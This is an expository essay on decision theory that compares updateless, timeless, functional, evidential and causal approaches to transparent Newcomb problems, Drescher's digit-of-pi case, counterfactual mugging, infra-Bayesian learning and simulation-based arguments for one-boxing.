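An agent that keeps using its original 50% probability for the coin pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends this. Dai pictures the agent as an algorithm that receives one string of data, containing all its memories and sensory input, and chooses an output string. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, the agent never revises the weights it gives to possible universes, and considers what effect its output for that data would have in each one.

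An agent facing a full box can leave the $1,000 because B's contents depend on its decision function. An agent in counterfactual mugging can't reason this way about the coin. If it pays, it does so for the sake of an outcome that it knows didn't happen and that no output of its function would have brought about. Arbital grants that updateful TDT doesn't in general get the highest score on problems of this kind and only "happens to" get it with the transparent boxes.

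### Drescher's digit of pi

So far it has been easy to tell which facts depend on the agent's output. Drescher thought TDT had no reliable way to do this. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), he describes a transparent problem with an extra mathematical fact.

The predictor has an infallible simulator, D, which determines whether the agent would one-box on seeing B full. She also picks some enormous number i at random, and a module, E, computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero. The agent knows i but can't calculate the digit, so it gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor fills B if and only if exactly one of these is true:

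- The agent would one-box on a full box.
- The digit is zero.

The agent sees a million dollars in B. It has no control over the digits of pi. Agents that would one-box find B full whenever the digit isn't zero, which is 90% of the time, while agents that would two-box find it full only when the digit is zero. If both kinds take both boxes when B is empty, one-boxers expect $900,100 and two-boxers expect $101,000.

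TDT needs a test for when one computation depends on another. Under the test Yudkowsky had given Drescher, a computation D depends on the agent's computation C if supposing a particular output for C lets the agent infer something new about D's output. In the clearest case, each possible output of C determines D's output.

The digit passes this test. The agent knows that B is full, so exactly one of the two conditions holds. It can therefore infer that the digit is zero if it supposes that it two-boxes, and that the digit isn't zero if it supposes that it one-boxes. TDT then has to treat the digit as depending on the agent's output. An agent with a large bet on the digit being zero would two-box to win the bet. Even without a bet, the digit changes to match each supposed act, so B stays full either way and two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

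Drescher stresses that the objection concerns "depends" as a technical test in TDT, not the word's everyday meaning. The test determines what is treated as changing along with the agent's output. In this case it gives the wrong result, so TDT recommends two-boxing when it should recommend one-boxing.

The pi problem is closely related to the disagreement between Arbital and MacDermott and colleagues. A zero digit reverses the effect of the prediction, as an error would, so the predictor is in effect right 90% of the time. If the agent treats the digit as a background fact, the earlier calculation applies with 90% in place of 99%, and the agent one-boxes if r is above about 10%. If it lets the digit change with its output, B stays full under both suppositions. An agent that holds a full box fixed in the standard problem likewise lets the predictor's error change with its output, because when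 it supposes that it two-boxes, it concludes that the predictor must have been wrong. Drescher's example shows that TDT's test for dependence can lead an agent to hold the box fixed instead of recomputing it.

Arbital describes a money-making trick that shows the difference between learning about something from the box and controlling it. An agent that has until the evening to choose could decide to one-box on a full box if and only if the stock market rises that day. If it sees that B is full, it should expect the market to rise, and it can buy call options, which pay off if prices go up. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the market has an even chance of rising, a full box makes a rise 99% likely. But the agent has arranged for its act to follow the market, so it would be absurd for it to one-box in the evening in order to make the market have risen.

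### Two repairs

Yudkowsky accepted that the pi case had exposed an unfinished part of his theory, and he suggested two ways to finish it. The first is to build a graph of mathematical facts, with arrows from each fact to the facts it makes true. If C's output were different, only the facts downstream of it would change, and the digits of pi presumably wouldn't be among them.

The second, which he preferred, is to treat mathematical knowledge differently if it comes from observing the world. The agent learned that exactly one of the two conditions holds by seeing a full box, not by proving it. The box is a physical object whose contents depend on both the simulation and the digit. If arrows run from each of these to the box, changing the simulation's output changes the box's contents but not the digit, just as switching off the sprinkler affects the lawn but not the rain.

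Drescher doubted that there is a clear line between the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true. Someone who reads the report has looked at a physical screen, but has surely learned some mathematics. If TDT can't use such knowledge to work out logical dependence, it will make even worse mistakes. An agent could also learn what is in box B as a mathematical result. A predictor could simulate the universe well enough to establish that its laws and initial conditions lead to a million dollars in B, and then tell the agent so. The agent would then face the original problem even with its eyes closed.

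He also questioned the graph of mathematical facts. If "makes true" only means "implies", the arrows could form cycles, since many facts imply each other. And if someone had a method for answering mathematical counterfactuals, TDT's other machinery would seem unnecessary, because the agent could just ask whether its one-boxing would entail that B holds a million dollars.

Yudkowsky then proposed a more specific rule, that once a computation finishes and affects something physical, whatever follows from it should count as an ordinary physical effect. He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc but said it also solved another problem. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect"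 written on it. The predictor may have predicted matching choices only because she simulated you and saw you defect, and cooperating wouldn't change what is on the paper. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you control X's choice only if the correlation between you doesn't come from someone having already computed your choice. He noted that without some such restriction, your decision would seem to control all sorts of unrelated things, including the weather.

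Drescher replied that the rule relies on the idea it is meant to explain. Under the rule, the agent draws arrows to physical facts that depend on its decision, so it must already know which facts those are. Yudkowsky said he could hope that the rule was a special case of something more elegant, "but it would only be hope".

An updateless agent avoids Drescher's example because it doesn't begin by assuming that B is full. Without that assumption, its own act implies nothing about the digit, so it compares $900,100 with $101,000 and one-boxes. But it still needs to know that the simulation depends on its output. Dai modelled the pi problem as a short computer program in which a single function, S, appears both where the agent acts and where the predictor simulates it, so supposing a different output for S changes both. Drescher pointed out that the simulator could instead contain a separate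 function, S1, whose output would in fact match that of S but would stay the same when the agent supposes a different output for S. Under that program the agent two-boxes, and the program represents the case as a causal decision theorist would. Drescher thought Dai's program was the right one but that someone still had to explain why, and giving up updating doesn't provide that explanation.

### What a logical counterfactual still lacks

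Yudkowsky's main argument for logical dependence is about what we should believe, not about choice. Suppose two calculators are again set to the same sum, this time on Mars and Venus, and you know their complete physical state before they leave Earth. By the usual rules for causal graphs, if neither of two things affects the other and you know all their common causes, learning about one should tell you nothing new about the other. But if you haven't done the sum, seeing the answer on Mars tells you what the calculator on Venus shows. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs another node for the sum's result, with an arrow to each calculator. Similarly, an agent that knows its own code and the predictor's, but not yet its own decision, needs a node for that decision, with arrows to its act and to the prediction.

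This is a good argument for using such a node in forecasts, but it doesn't show that an agent should evaluate its acts by intervening on that node. Drescher worried that TDT "postulates the desired answer" at this point. A causal decision theorist could accept the node, use it to predict what is in an opaque box, and still intervene on the physical act when choosing.

Working out what would follow from a different output is harder still. That output may be mathematically impossible, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so supposing it implies both that B is full and that B is empty. Mathematicians seem to use a more informative kind of implication. They understood that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved either, and they learned something from this that they would not learn from "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true".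 Yudkowsky offers this as a sign that such a relation exists, but nobody in the exchange could say what it is.

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes on seeing a full box. This is possible, and a predictor that studies agents would respond to it. The agent would still need to decide what to hold fixed while imagining that it is a different kind of agent, and whether that includes its evidence about the predictor.

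Experiments can't settle the matter either, as far as anyone knows. MacDermott and colleagues compare what each theory needs to learn about the world. An EDT agent can watch similar agents and record what they see, do and receive. For CDT, an experimenter can randomly assign acts to similar agents in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For logical dependence, an agent would have to learn what happens when a function has an output that it doesn't have. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we can't yet say how an agent could learn this, even in principle.

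The difficulty is greatest with realistic predictors. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's code, it is fairly clear what depends on the agent's output. Yudkowsky lists cases that TDT doesn't yet cover, including computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about another without simulating it. A driver who studies a hitchhiker's face belongs to the second group, and perhaps the first.

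### Drescher's "would be-if" relation

Drescher's account of why the box counts as depending on the choice doesn't mention algorithms. In his 2009 talk, he calls the relevant relation "would be-if", or subjunctive, and introduces it with an example that has no predictor.

Suppose the universe is deterministic, and a past state of the universe has property P if and only if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being raised a billion years later. If Drescher wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now. If he wants it not to have had P, he only has to keep his hand down. He doesn't change or cause anything in the past either way. But he has as much choice about whether the past had P as he has about raising his hand, and if he wants the past to have had P, it would be silly to keep his hand down on the ground that the past is fixed.

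The predictor puts the million in B if the earlier state of the universe was one that leads the agent to take only B when it sees that B is full. Drescher therefore holds that if the agent were to take both boxes, the earlier state would have been different and B would have been empty. The agent can accept this while being certain that B is full, because the claim is about what would be true if the agent did something it won't in fact do.

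This adds two things to TDT. First, it answers the complaint that the agent ignores what it sees, since the agent denies only that it would have seen the same thing whatever it did. Second, an agent doesn't have to think of itself as an abstract computation. Drescher gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. They may reason alike, but each wants points for himself, so neither is simply the reasoning they share. Drescher would rather say that if he, Gary, were to cooperate, then Yudkowsky would too. He thinks this is equivalent to TDT but makes the theory easier to compare with its rivals, since they can all be seen as answers to what would be the case if a particular person acted in a particular way.

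But the relation doesn't determine what to hold fixed. Property P has to match the hand because Drescher defined it that way. An agent that sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes has to let either the contents of B or the success of the prediction vary. Drescher lets the contents vary, and a causal decision theorist lets the success of the prediction vary. Drescher acknowledges that he is offering intuitions about what a theory of the relation should conclude, and that a fully convincing case would need the theory itself.

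The relation also doesn't explain everything Drescher recommends. In *Good and Real*, he discusses a case much like counterfactual mugging and thinks the agent should give up the smaller sum there too. But if the coin has landed tails, it isn't true that it would have landed heads had the agent paid. Drescher argues separately that in such cases the agent should keep using the coin's original odds, even after it knows how the coin landed.

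## Choosing a policy without updating

An agent that updates on seeing a full box and then recomputes the box's contents leaves the $1,000 only if, before looking, it assigned a high enough probability to leaving it. This condition doesn't apply to an FDT agent, because it doesn't update on what it sees in the box.

### FDT's calculation in front of a full box

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent called Fiona, who faces the full-box rule. Her model has one variable for her decision function's output when B is full and another for its output when B is empty. The output for "full" influences both the prediction and her act, while the output for "empty" influences only her act. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which output she acts on. Another variable represents whether the predictor is right, which Fiona thinks is 99% likely.

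This model refers to itself, since it has a variable for the output of the function that uses the model. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as harmless. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself, and Fiona doesn't need to know her output before she has chosen it.

When Fiona sees that B is full, she leaves all her probabilities as they were. The sight of the box only tells her which variable to intervene on. Let q be the probability that she would two-box on an empty box. She tries both outputs for "full":

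- **One-box.** If the predictor is right, B is full and Fiona gets $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, B is empty, and her output for "empty" takes over, which is worth q × $1,000. The total is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10.
- **Two-box.** If the predictor is right, B is empty and Fiona gets q × $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, B is full and she gets $1,001,000. The total is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990.

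The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00". With q = 1, the total is $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is better by at least $979,010 whatever q is, so Fiona leaves the $1,000.

An agent that updates and recomputes gets the same two figures if it had thought it was 50% likely to one-box. Fiona gets them however likely she thought she was to one-box, because seeing the full box doesn't change her 99% confidence in the predictor. So a lifelong two-boxer who takes a full box as evidence that the predictor erred would one-box if she switched to FDT.

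The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this case doesn't match their arithmetic. They say that Fiona maximises

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,\text{full})=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=\text{full})$$

The term "OBS = full" in Fiona's formula is almost certainly a slip. CDT's formula uses this term to condition on an observation, but the text says that Fiona doesn't condition on what she sees. The general formula for FDT has no such term, and the published sums keep the branches in which B is empty. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get an agent that conditions on the observation after intervening and so drops those branches. It would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, and would take both boxes.

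### One response or a whole policy

Fiona chooses only her response to a full box and treats her response to an empty one as something she may be unsure about. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer the agent to compare whole policies, but that this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents, none of which appear in their paper. Under the full-box rule, comparing whole policies makes no difference because q never changes the answer.

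It can make a difference for a single agent under the both-contents rule. Suppose the agent is sure that it would two-box on an empty box. The predictor will then probably leave B empty whatever the agent would do with a full one, so one-boxing on a full box is worth $10,990 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. If the agent is instead sure that it would two-box on a full box, one-boxing on an empty box is worth $10,010 and two-boxing is again worth $11,000. Expecting to two-box in either case makes two-boxing the better choice in the other, so the agent always two-boxes, although always one-boxing would earn it $990,000.

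A little self-doubt is enough to get an agent out of this trap, because one-boxing on a full box becomes the better response once the agent thinks there is more than about a 1 in 98,000 chance that it would one-box on an empty one. An agent that compares the four policies directly doesn't need the doubt, because it sees the $990,000 at once.

### Updateless EDT and CDT

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a theory that chooses a whole policy without conditioning on observations, and they make EDT and CDT updateless by having them do the same. For a policy π, updateless EDT maximises 𝔼(V | π), and updateless CDT maximises 𝔼(V | do(π)).

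Updateless EDT treats having a policy as evidence about what the predictor did. Given the conforming policy, B is 99% likely to be full, so that policy is worth $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for always two-boxing. The agent therefore one-boxes when it sees that B is full. It also refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, because refusing has the smaller average loss when judged before any letter arrives.

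Updateless CDT gets the same figures for the boxes through causal reasoning. The agent had its policy before the predictor studied it, so the policy is an ordinary cause of the prediction, and intervening on the policy changes the prediction. This avoids the need to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, so an agent can one-box after seeing what is in both boxes without appealing to logical dependence.

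A causal decision theorist may doubt that updateless CDT is still CDT. An agent in front of the boxes can decide how to act now, but it can't cause itself to have had a different policy last week. If it intervenes on its present choice, the prediction stays fixed and two-boxing pays more. Updateless CDT one-boxes because it places the intervention before the prediction, at a time when the agent may not have been choosing anything.

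The causal route also depends on how the predictor gets her information. Suppose she studies a copy of the source code used to build the agent, and never the agent itself. The code is then a common cause of the agent's policy and the prediction. Changing this agent's policy would not affect the copy, so updateless CDT would two-box when the box is full. Updateless EDT and FDT would still one-box.

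Both updateless variants have a practical advantage over FDT, because an agent could learn what it needs to know by the same methods as for ordinary EDT and CDT, applied to policies instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers already suspect are badly defined.

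### Six theories, two design choices

MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories (EDT, CDT and FDT, each with and without updating) on the ordinary Newcomb problem, the transparent version and a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The twins run identical source code, and neither can affect what the other does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, both get $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

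| Theory | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent, B full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Decision theories can differ in how the agent evaluates its possible choices (by conditioning, physical intervention or logical intervention) and in whether it updates on what it observes, which gives six theories. In the transparent problem, the three that update two-box and the three updateless ones one-box. In the twins' dilemma, the two causal theories, which use physical intervention, defect and the other four cooperate. Updating makes no difference to the twins because neither observes anything before choosing. Updateless CDT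 still defects because one twin's policy has no physical effect on the other's.

The entry for updateful FDT in the transparent problem assumes that the agent treats the full box as fixed. An agent that recomputes the contents would usually one-box, so this entry is less certain than the others.

The word "updateless" describes only part of how updateless CDT differs from CDT. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent has nothing relevant to update on, yet updateless CDT one-boxes and CDT two-boxes. The difference must come from choosing a policy instead of an act. This raises the question of whether an agent who chooses a policy but still updates would also one-box when the boxes are transparent.

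It wouldn't. Suppose the agent compares policies but conditions on seeing a full box. The value of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \pi, \text{full}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{full} \mid \pi) \times V(\pi, \text{full})}{\Pr(\text{full} \mid \pi)} = V(\pi, \text{full})$$

where V(π, full) is what the policy earns from a full box. The conforming policy's great advantage was that it made a full box 99% likely instead of 1% likely, and this probability cancels out. What remains is $1,000,000 for either policy that one-boxes on a full box and $1,001,000 for either policy that two-boxes on it. MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard to construct any reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would choose differently by comparing policies than by comparing acts. This is why they prefer to call the idea "updatelessness" and not "policy selection".

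Giving up updating while still comparing bare acts doesn't work either, because the agent can no longer respond differently to a full box and an empty one. CDT would still two-box in both cases, while EDT would one-box in both. Consider the EDT agent that always two-boxes on an empty box and thinks it 50% likely that it would one-box on a full one. Before it looks, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, because it one-boxes only when B is full, and two-boxing is worth about $10,900. If it kept using these figures after looking, it would one-box even when B is empty, giving up $1,000 and gaining nothing under the full-box rule.

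So the agent has to both set aside what it saw and choose something the prediction depends on. That dependence can be evidential, causal or logical, and the transparent problem gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

### Who gains when the agent doesn't update

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 even though it knows the coin has already landed the wrong way. Many people find this harder to accept than one-boxing on a full box. The essay *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a reason. In "all-upside" cases, the agent that acts is also the one that gains. The essay's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which the agent that acts no longer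 believes exist.

A commenter on the essay replied that in both types the gains go to a different possible self. In the commenter's view, the difference is that the agent in counterfactual mugging exists whatever it does, whereas in Agent Simulates Predictor a different act would remove the situation the agent is in. The essay's author largely agreed, and added that the way an all-upside choice rules out possible worlds is certainly an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble. The author also noted that the two tests might give different answers.

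They do differ when the boxes are transparent. The table shows the best policy under each rule and what happens to an agent that follows it.

| Rule and best policy | Predictor is right (99%) | Predictor is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-box: conforming | Sees B full, leaves $1,000, gets $1,000,000 | Sees B empty, gets $1,000 |
| Empty-box: contrarian | Sees B full, gets $1,001,000 | Sees B empty, leaves $1,000, gets nothing |
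| Both-contents: always one-box | Sees B full, leaves $1,000, gets $1,000,000 | Sees B empty, leaves $1,000, gets nothing |

Under the full-box rule, the agent that leaves the $1,000 also gets the million. Its policy therefore makes it better off, provided one accepts that B would probably have been empty if the agent were a two-boxer. A causal decision theorist rejects this and says the agent has simply lost $1,000.

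Under the empty-box rule, the agent gives up money only when it sees an empty box, and then it goes home with nothing. The gains go to the versions that see a full box. This is a mixed-upside case by the essay's test but not by the commenter's, because an agent that leaves the $1,000 beside an empty box makes it unlikely that it would have seen an empty box. The both-contents rule combines the two situations, so the answer depends on what the agent sees. The actual-choice rule can't be classified, because it doesn't determine what some agents would see.

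If the predictor never errs, the right-hand column no longer applies. No agent with any of these policies ever sees an empty box, so none gives up $1,000 for the sake of another possible self. With a fallible predictor, even the full-box case involves a gamble, because an agent that always two-boxes gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong. But the gamble is worth taking even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

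### The need for a prior

An updateless agent has to judge its policies using beliefs other than its current ones. In the textbook problem, it can use the beliefs it had just before it saw what was in the boxes. But a real agent has been observing things all its life, and it isn't obvious how far back it should go.

The earlier the beliefs an updateless agent uses to choose its policy, the more strange possibilities it has to take into account. Suppose an agent's earliest beliefs gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that it lived in a world where an eccentric pays $2 billion to anyone who *would* take both boxes in the situation the agent now faces. It has since learned that it doesn't live in that world. An updating agent would ignore the eccentric. An updateless agent still counts the possibility, which adds $2,000,000 to the value of two-boxing and outweighs the $979,010 it would gain by one-boxing.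 It therefore takes both boxes, even though the eccentric's money would go only to a version of itself that it knows isn't real.

A sensible prior might give such an eccentric far less weight, or balance her against another who rewards one-boxers. But the agent's behaviour then depends on how well someone chose its prior, and later evidence can't correct a bad choice as it usually does for an updating agent.

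*Two Types of Updatelessness* and its comments discuss a further problem, which mathematical facts raise. Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging checks whether some large number is prime instead of flipping a coin. If the agent chooses its policy after working out the answer, it will refuse to pay whenever the answer goes against it. It will pay in that case only if it chooses before it knows the answer. But an agent that has done hardly any reasoning may not even understand the problem, and could choose a terrible policy. The author sees no clear line between thinking too little and thinking too much before choosing, and calls the result a messy compromise.

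A commenter suggested that the agent should instead judge from the predictor's state of ignorance when she picked the question. The author objected that a predictor with odd beliefs could then get the agent to accept bad bets. An updateless agent is meant never to have a reason to replace its own way of choosing, which requires using its own prior.

These difficulties matter less for a full box under the full-box rule than for counterfactual mugging. An agent can be quite wrong about the predictor's accuracy and still choose the right policy. But it could choose the wrong one if its prior gave enough weight to billion-dollar eccentrics.

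### Learning from boxes the agent never sees

So far the agent has known the predictor's rule from the start. Suppose instead that it has to learn how to respond by playing the full-box problem every day against a predictor who never errs. An agent that would two-box on seeing B full finds B empty every time and takes the $1,000. It never sees what would happen if it were willing to leave the $1,000 when B is full, and it can't find out by one-boxing in front of a full B, because it never gets one.

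The agent could experiment with whole policies. On some days it could adopt the policy of one-boxing on a full box, and it would soon notice that B is full on exactly those days. But this is blind trial and error, and the number of policies grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with two possible acts and ten possible observations.

In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, often by estimating how good each act is in each situation. Such a program gets no data about full boxes if it never sees one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a more general result from James Bell and colleagues (2021). When rewards can depend on an agent's policy, such programs can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never find the best policy.

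Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets an agent leave some questions without probabilities, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent puts a probability on every possibility. The infra-Bayesian agent then picks the policy with the best worst case.

The agent models a predictor by leaving open which policy the predictor has attributed to it. If the agent does something that the attributed policy rules out, it treats the whole history as contradictory and assigns it the best possible value. A misprediction that the agent can expose is therefore never the worst case. Early versions of the theory handled such contradictions by sending the agent to an imaginary state of infinite reward, called Nirvana.

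With an opaque box, this leads the agent to one-box. A one-boxer would get nothing if the predictor had expected two-boxing and left B empty, but the model doesn't count this as a bad outcome because the agent's choice contradicts the prediction. The worst remaining case for a one-boxer is a correct prediction, which pays $1,000,000, while a correct prediction pays a two-boxer $1,000.

The argument fails with transparent boxes if the predictor follows the full-box rule and never errs. Suppose she mistakes a conforming agent for one that always two-boxes. She leaves B empty, and the agent sees the empty box and takes both, as she expected. It never sees a full box, so it can't prove her wrong by one-boxing. Its worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either policy.

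The condition that fails here is called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, it requires that what happens to an agent not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. More exactly, a problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy P such that any policy that never leads the agent to do something P rules out is also a best policy. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, an agent that always two-boxes always sees an empty box and takes both. The conforming policy also takes both boxes when the box is empty, so this agent never does anything that policy rules out. Yet it gets $1,000, while a conforming agent gets $1,000,000.

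The empty-box rule passes the test even with a perfect predictor. The contrarian policy is best there, and an agent with any other policy eventually does something a contrarian wouldn't. A misjudged contrarian finds B empty, one-boxes and so exposes the mistake. Perfect prediction does no harm when an agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but it causes trouble when an agent has to make a good situation worse to bring it about, because the predictor can then withhold the good situation and never be caught. The both-contents rule fails the test for a similar reason. If the predictor mistakes an agent that always one-boxes for a contrarian, she leaves B empty, and the agent one-boxes as she expected and gets nothing.

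Rare errors by the predictor fix the full-box case. Suppose she mistakenly fills B 1% of the time when she expects an agent to two-box on a full box, and makes no other errors. A conforming agent that she has misjudged then has a 1% chance in each round of seeing a full box, one-boxing and exposing the misprediction. This isn't enough to separate the policies in a single round, but over many rounds a misjudgement is likely to be exposed. The table gives the worst-case average per round, counting any exposed misprediction as worth the top prize of $1,001,000 a round.

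| Rounds | Conforming | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | About $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | About $964,000 | $11,000 |

In the worst case for 1,000 rounds, the predictor misjudges the conforming agent in about 100 rounds and judges it correctly in the rest. As the number of rounds grows, the worst case approaches $1,000,000 per round, which is what a conforming agent gets when the predictor judges it correctly. This holds for any error rate above zero, but takes longer when the rate is smaller. If the predictor fills B by mistake only once in a million rounds, the agent needs several million rounds before its worst case is close to $1,000,000 per round.

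The infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent when the predictor is perfect, but over repeated rounds it one-boxes when the predictor is imperfect. Small errors have the opposite effect on EDT, because they can make an agent that one-boxes with a perfect predictor two-box instead.

A general theorem underlies these results. If a problem is pseudocausal, then over many rounds the best worst-case value in the model approaches the best result any policy can achieve in the problem, and a policy that does best in the model also does best in the problem. An infra-Bayesian agent that includes this model among its hypotheses must therefore end up with a best policy if it learns well. The theorem doesn't supply a practical learning method, and it assumes that the agent's hypotheses already include the right kind of predictor.

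Critics object that the treatment of contradictions is a trick, because the modeller decides by hand which histories shouldn't count and gives them a value that makes the agent ignore them, which builds in the answer. Defenders reply that the purpose is to let an agent learn, which EDT and CDT in their usual form take for granted. Some defenders would also make pseudocausality a condition for a fair problem. A learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so they think it is too much to ask the learner to keep following the policy that was best under that hypothesis. On this view, an agent shouldn't be faulted for failing to one-box when the predictor is perfect. This is a real concession, because FDT one-boxes even when the predictor is perfect.

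Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on the ordinary Newcomb problem, where one box is opaque. Box A held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chose a probability of one-boxing, and the predictor read that probability with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. One-boxing is the best policy if the accuracy is above 55%, and two-boxing is best if it is lower. The agent consistently chose the best policy, but it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so, as Aryal and colleagues say, it had nothing to learn. They also note that an EDT agent would one-box in this game.

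## Agents that may be inside the predictor's simulation

An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because it chooses with the beliefs it had before it looked. An ordinary CDT agent may leave it too if the predictor works by simulating the agent in detail, showing the simulation a full box and watching what it does. An agent that sees a million dollars then can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. If it is simulated, its choice comes before the predictor fills the real box and helps determine whether she does.

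The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he applies it to the ordinary problem, where the argument doesn't have to account for a million the agent can see.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong essay, replies to the common objection that a theory is no longer CDT if it lets a choice influence an earlier prediction. It gives the two agents separate names. The predictor scans Agent A, runs a copy called Agent B, and fills the boxes according to B's choice. Then A chooses. Only B's choice influences the prediction, so no causation runs backwards in time. The only oddity is that neither agent knows which one it is. A commenter compares this to knowing that you descend from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild,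 which is no obstacle to causal reasoning.

### The threshold for leaving the $1,000

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the argument to transparent boxes and points out that even a small probability of being in the simulation could be enough. The exact threshold below is a new calculation. It assumes the full-box rule, a single simulation, and a CDT agent that wants the real agent to get as much money as possible, whether it is the real agent or the simulated one.

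Let s be the agent's credence, after it sees a full box, that it is inside the simulation. CDT holds fixed whatever the agent's act doesn't cause, including how the other copy would respond to each box. Suppose the agent expects the other copy to one-box on a full box and two-box on an empty one.

- If the agent is inside the simulation, one-boxing fills the real box and the real agent gets $1,000,000. Two-boxing leaves the real box empty and the real agent gets $1,000. One-boxing therefore gains $999,000.
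- If the agent is real, the million is already there, and one-boxing loses $1,000.

One-boxing is better when

$$s \times 999{,}000 \;>\; (1-s) \times 1{,}000$$

which holds when s is above 1 in 1,000. This is just the amount in A divided by the amount in a full B. If the predictor does the opposite of what the simulation indicates 1% of the time, the threshold rises only to about 1 in 980.

At s = 50%, one-boxing is worth $499,000 more than two-boxing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives $499,500 for the opaque version. The figures differ because the real agent can see and respond to an empty box only in the transparent version.

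Seeing a full box also affects s. Suppose again that the predictor follows the simulation 99% of the time, and consider 100 games. If the agent would one-box on a full box, 100 simulated agents and 99 real ones see a full box, so s is about 50%. If it would two-box, 100 simulated agents see a full box but only one real agent does, so s is about 99%.

So a lifelong two-boxer who finds B full should be nearly certain that she is inside the simulation, and one-boxing is then worth about $970,000 more to her than two-boxing. When the same two-boxer applied TDT, she took the full box as a sign that the predictor had made a mistake, so she two-boxed. Here, being inside the simulation is a likelier explanation than a mistake, and it favours one-boxing.

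The argument also applies to counterfactual mugging, where TDT agents refuse to pay. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulated agent that it landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then 50% likely to be in the simulation, where paying earns the real agent $10,000. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 on average, the same as before the flip. The agent has updated on everything it has seen, but it doesn't assume that the predictor told the truth about the coin.

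### Whether the prediction contains anyone

Aaronson expects a simulation because you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd or even number of letters. He concludes that a reliable predictor needs a model of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. But his argument applies only to a predictor that can predict people who choose this way. If few people do, a predictor could be right 99% of the time without knowing anything about your childhood friends.

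Neal argues in August 2026 that the right choice depends on which of two methods the predictor uses. The first is ordinary statistics. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who knows only each person's group can correctly predict the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers if she makes some of her predictions at random. This is accurate enough that EDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary problem. But nobody facing this predictor has reason to think they are part of the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing, which Neal thinks is right.

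The second method is to simulate the person's thoughts. Neal thinks that accuracy of around 99.99% would require this, because a choice can depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He assumes that a detailed enough simulation of someone's thoughts would be conscious. The person choosing should then think it 50% likely that they are the simulated one, so under CDT they should one-box. If a simulation could reproduce the choice without being conscious, a conscious person would know that they weren't in it, and Neal would treat the case like prediction from statistics.

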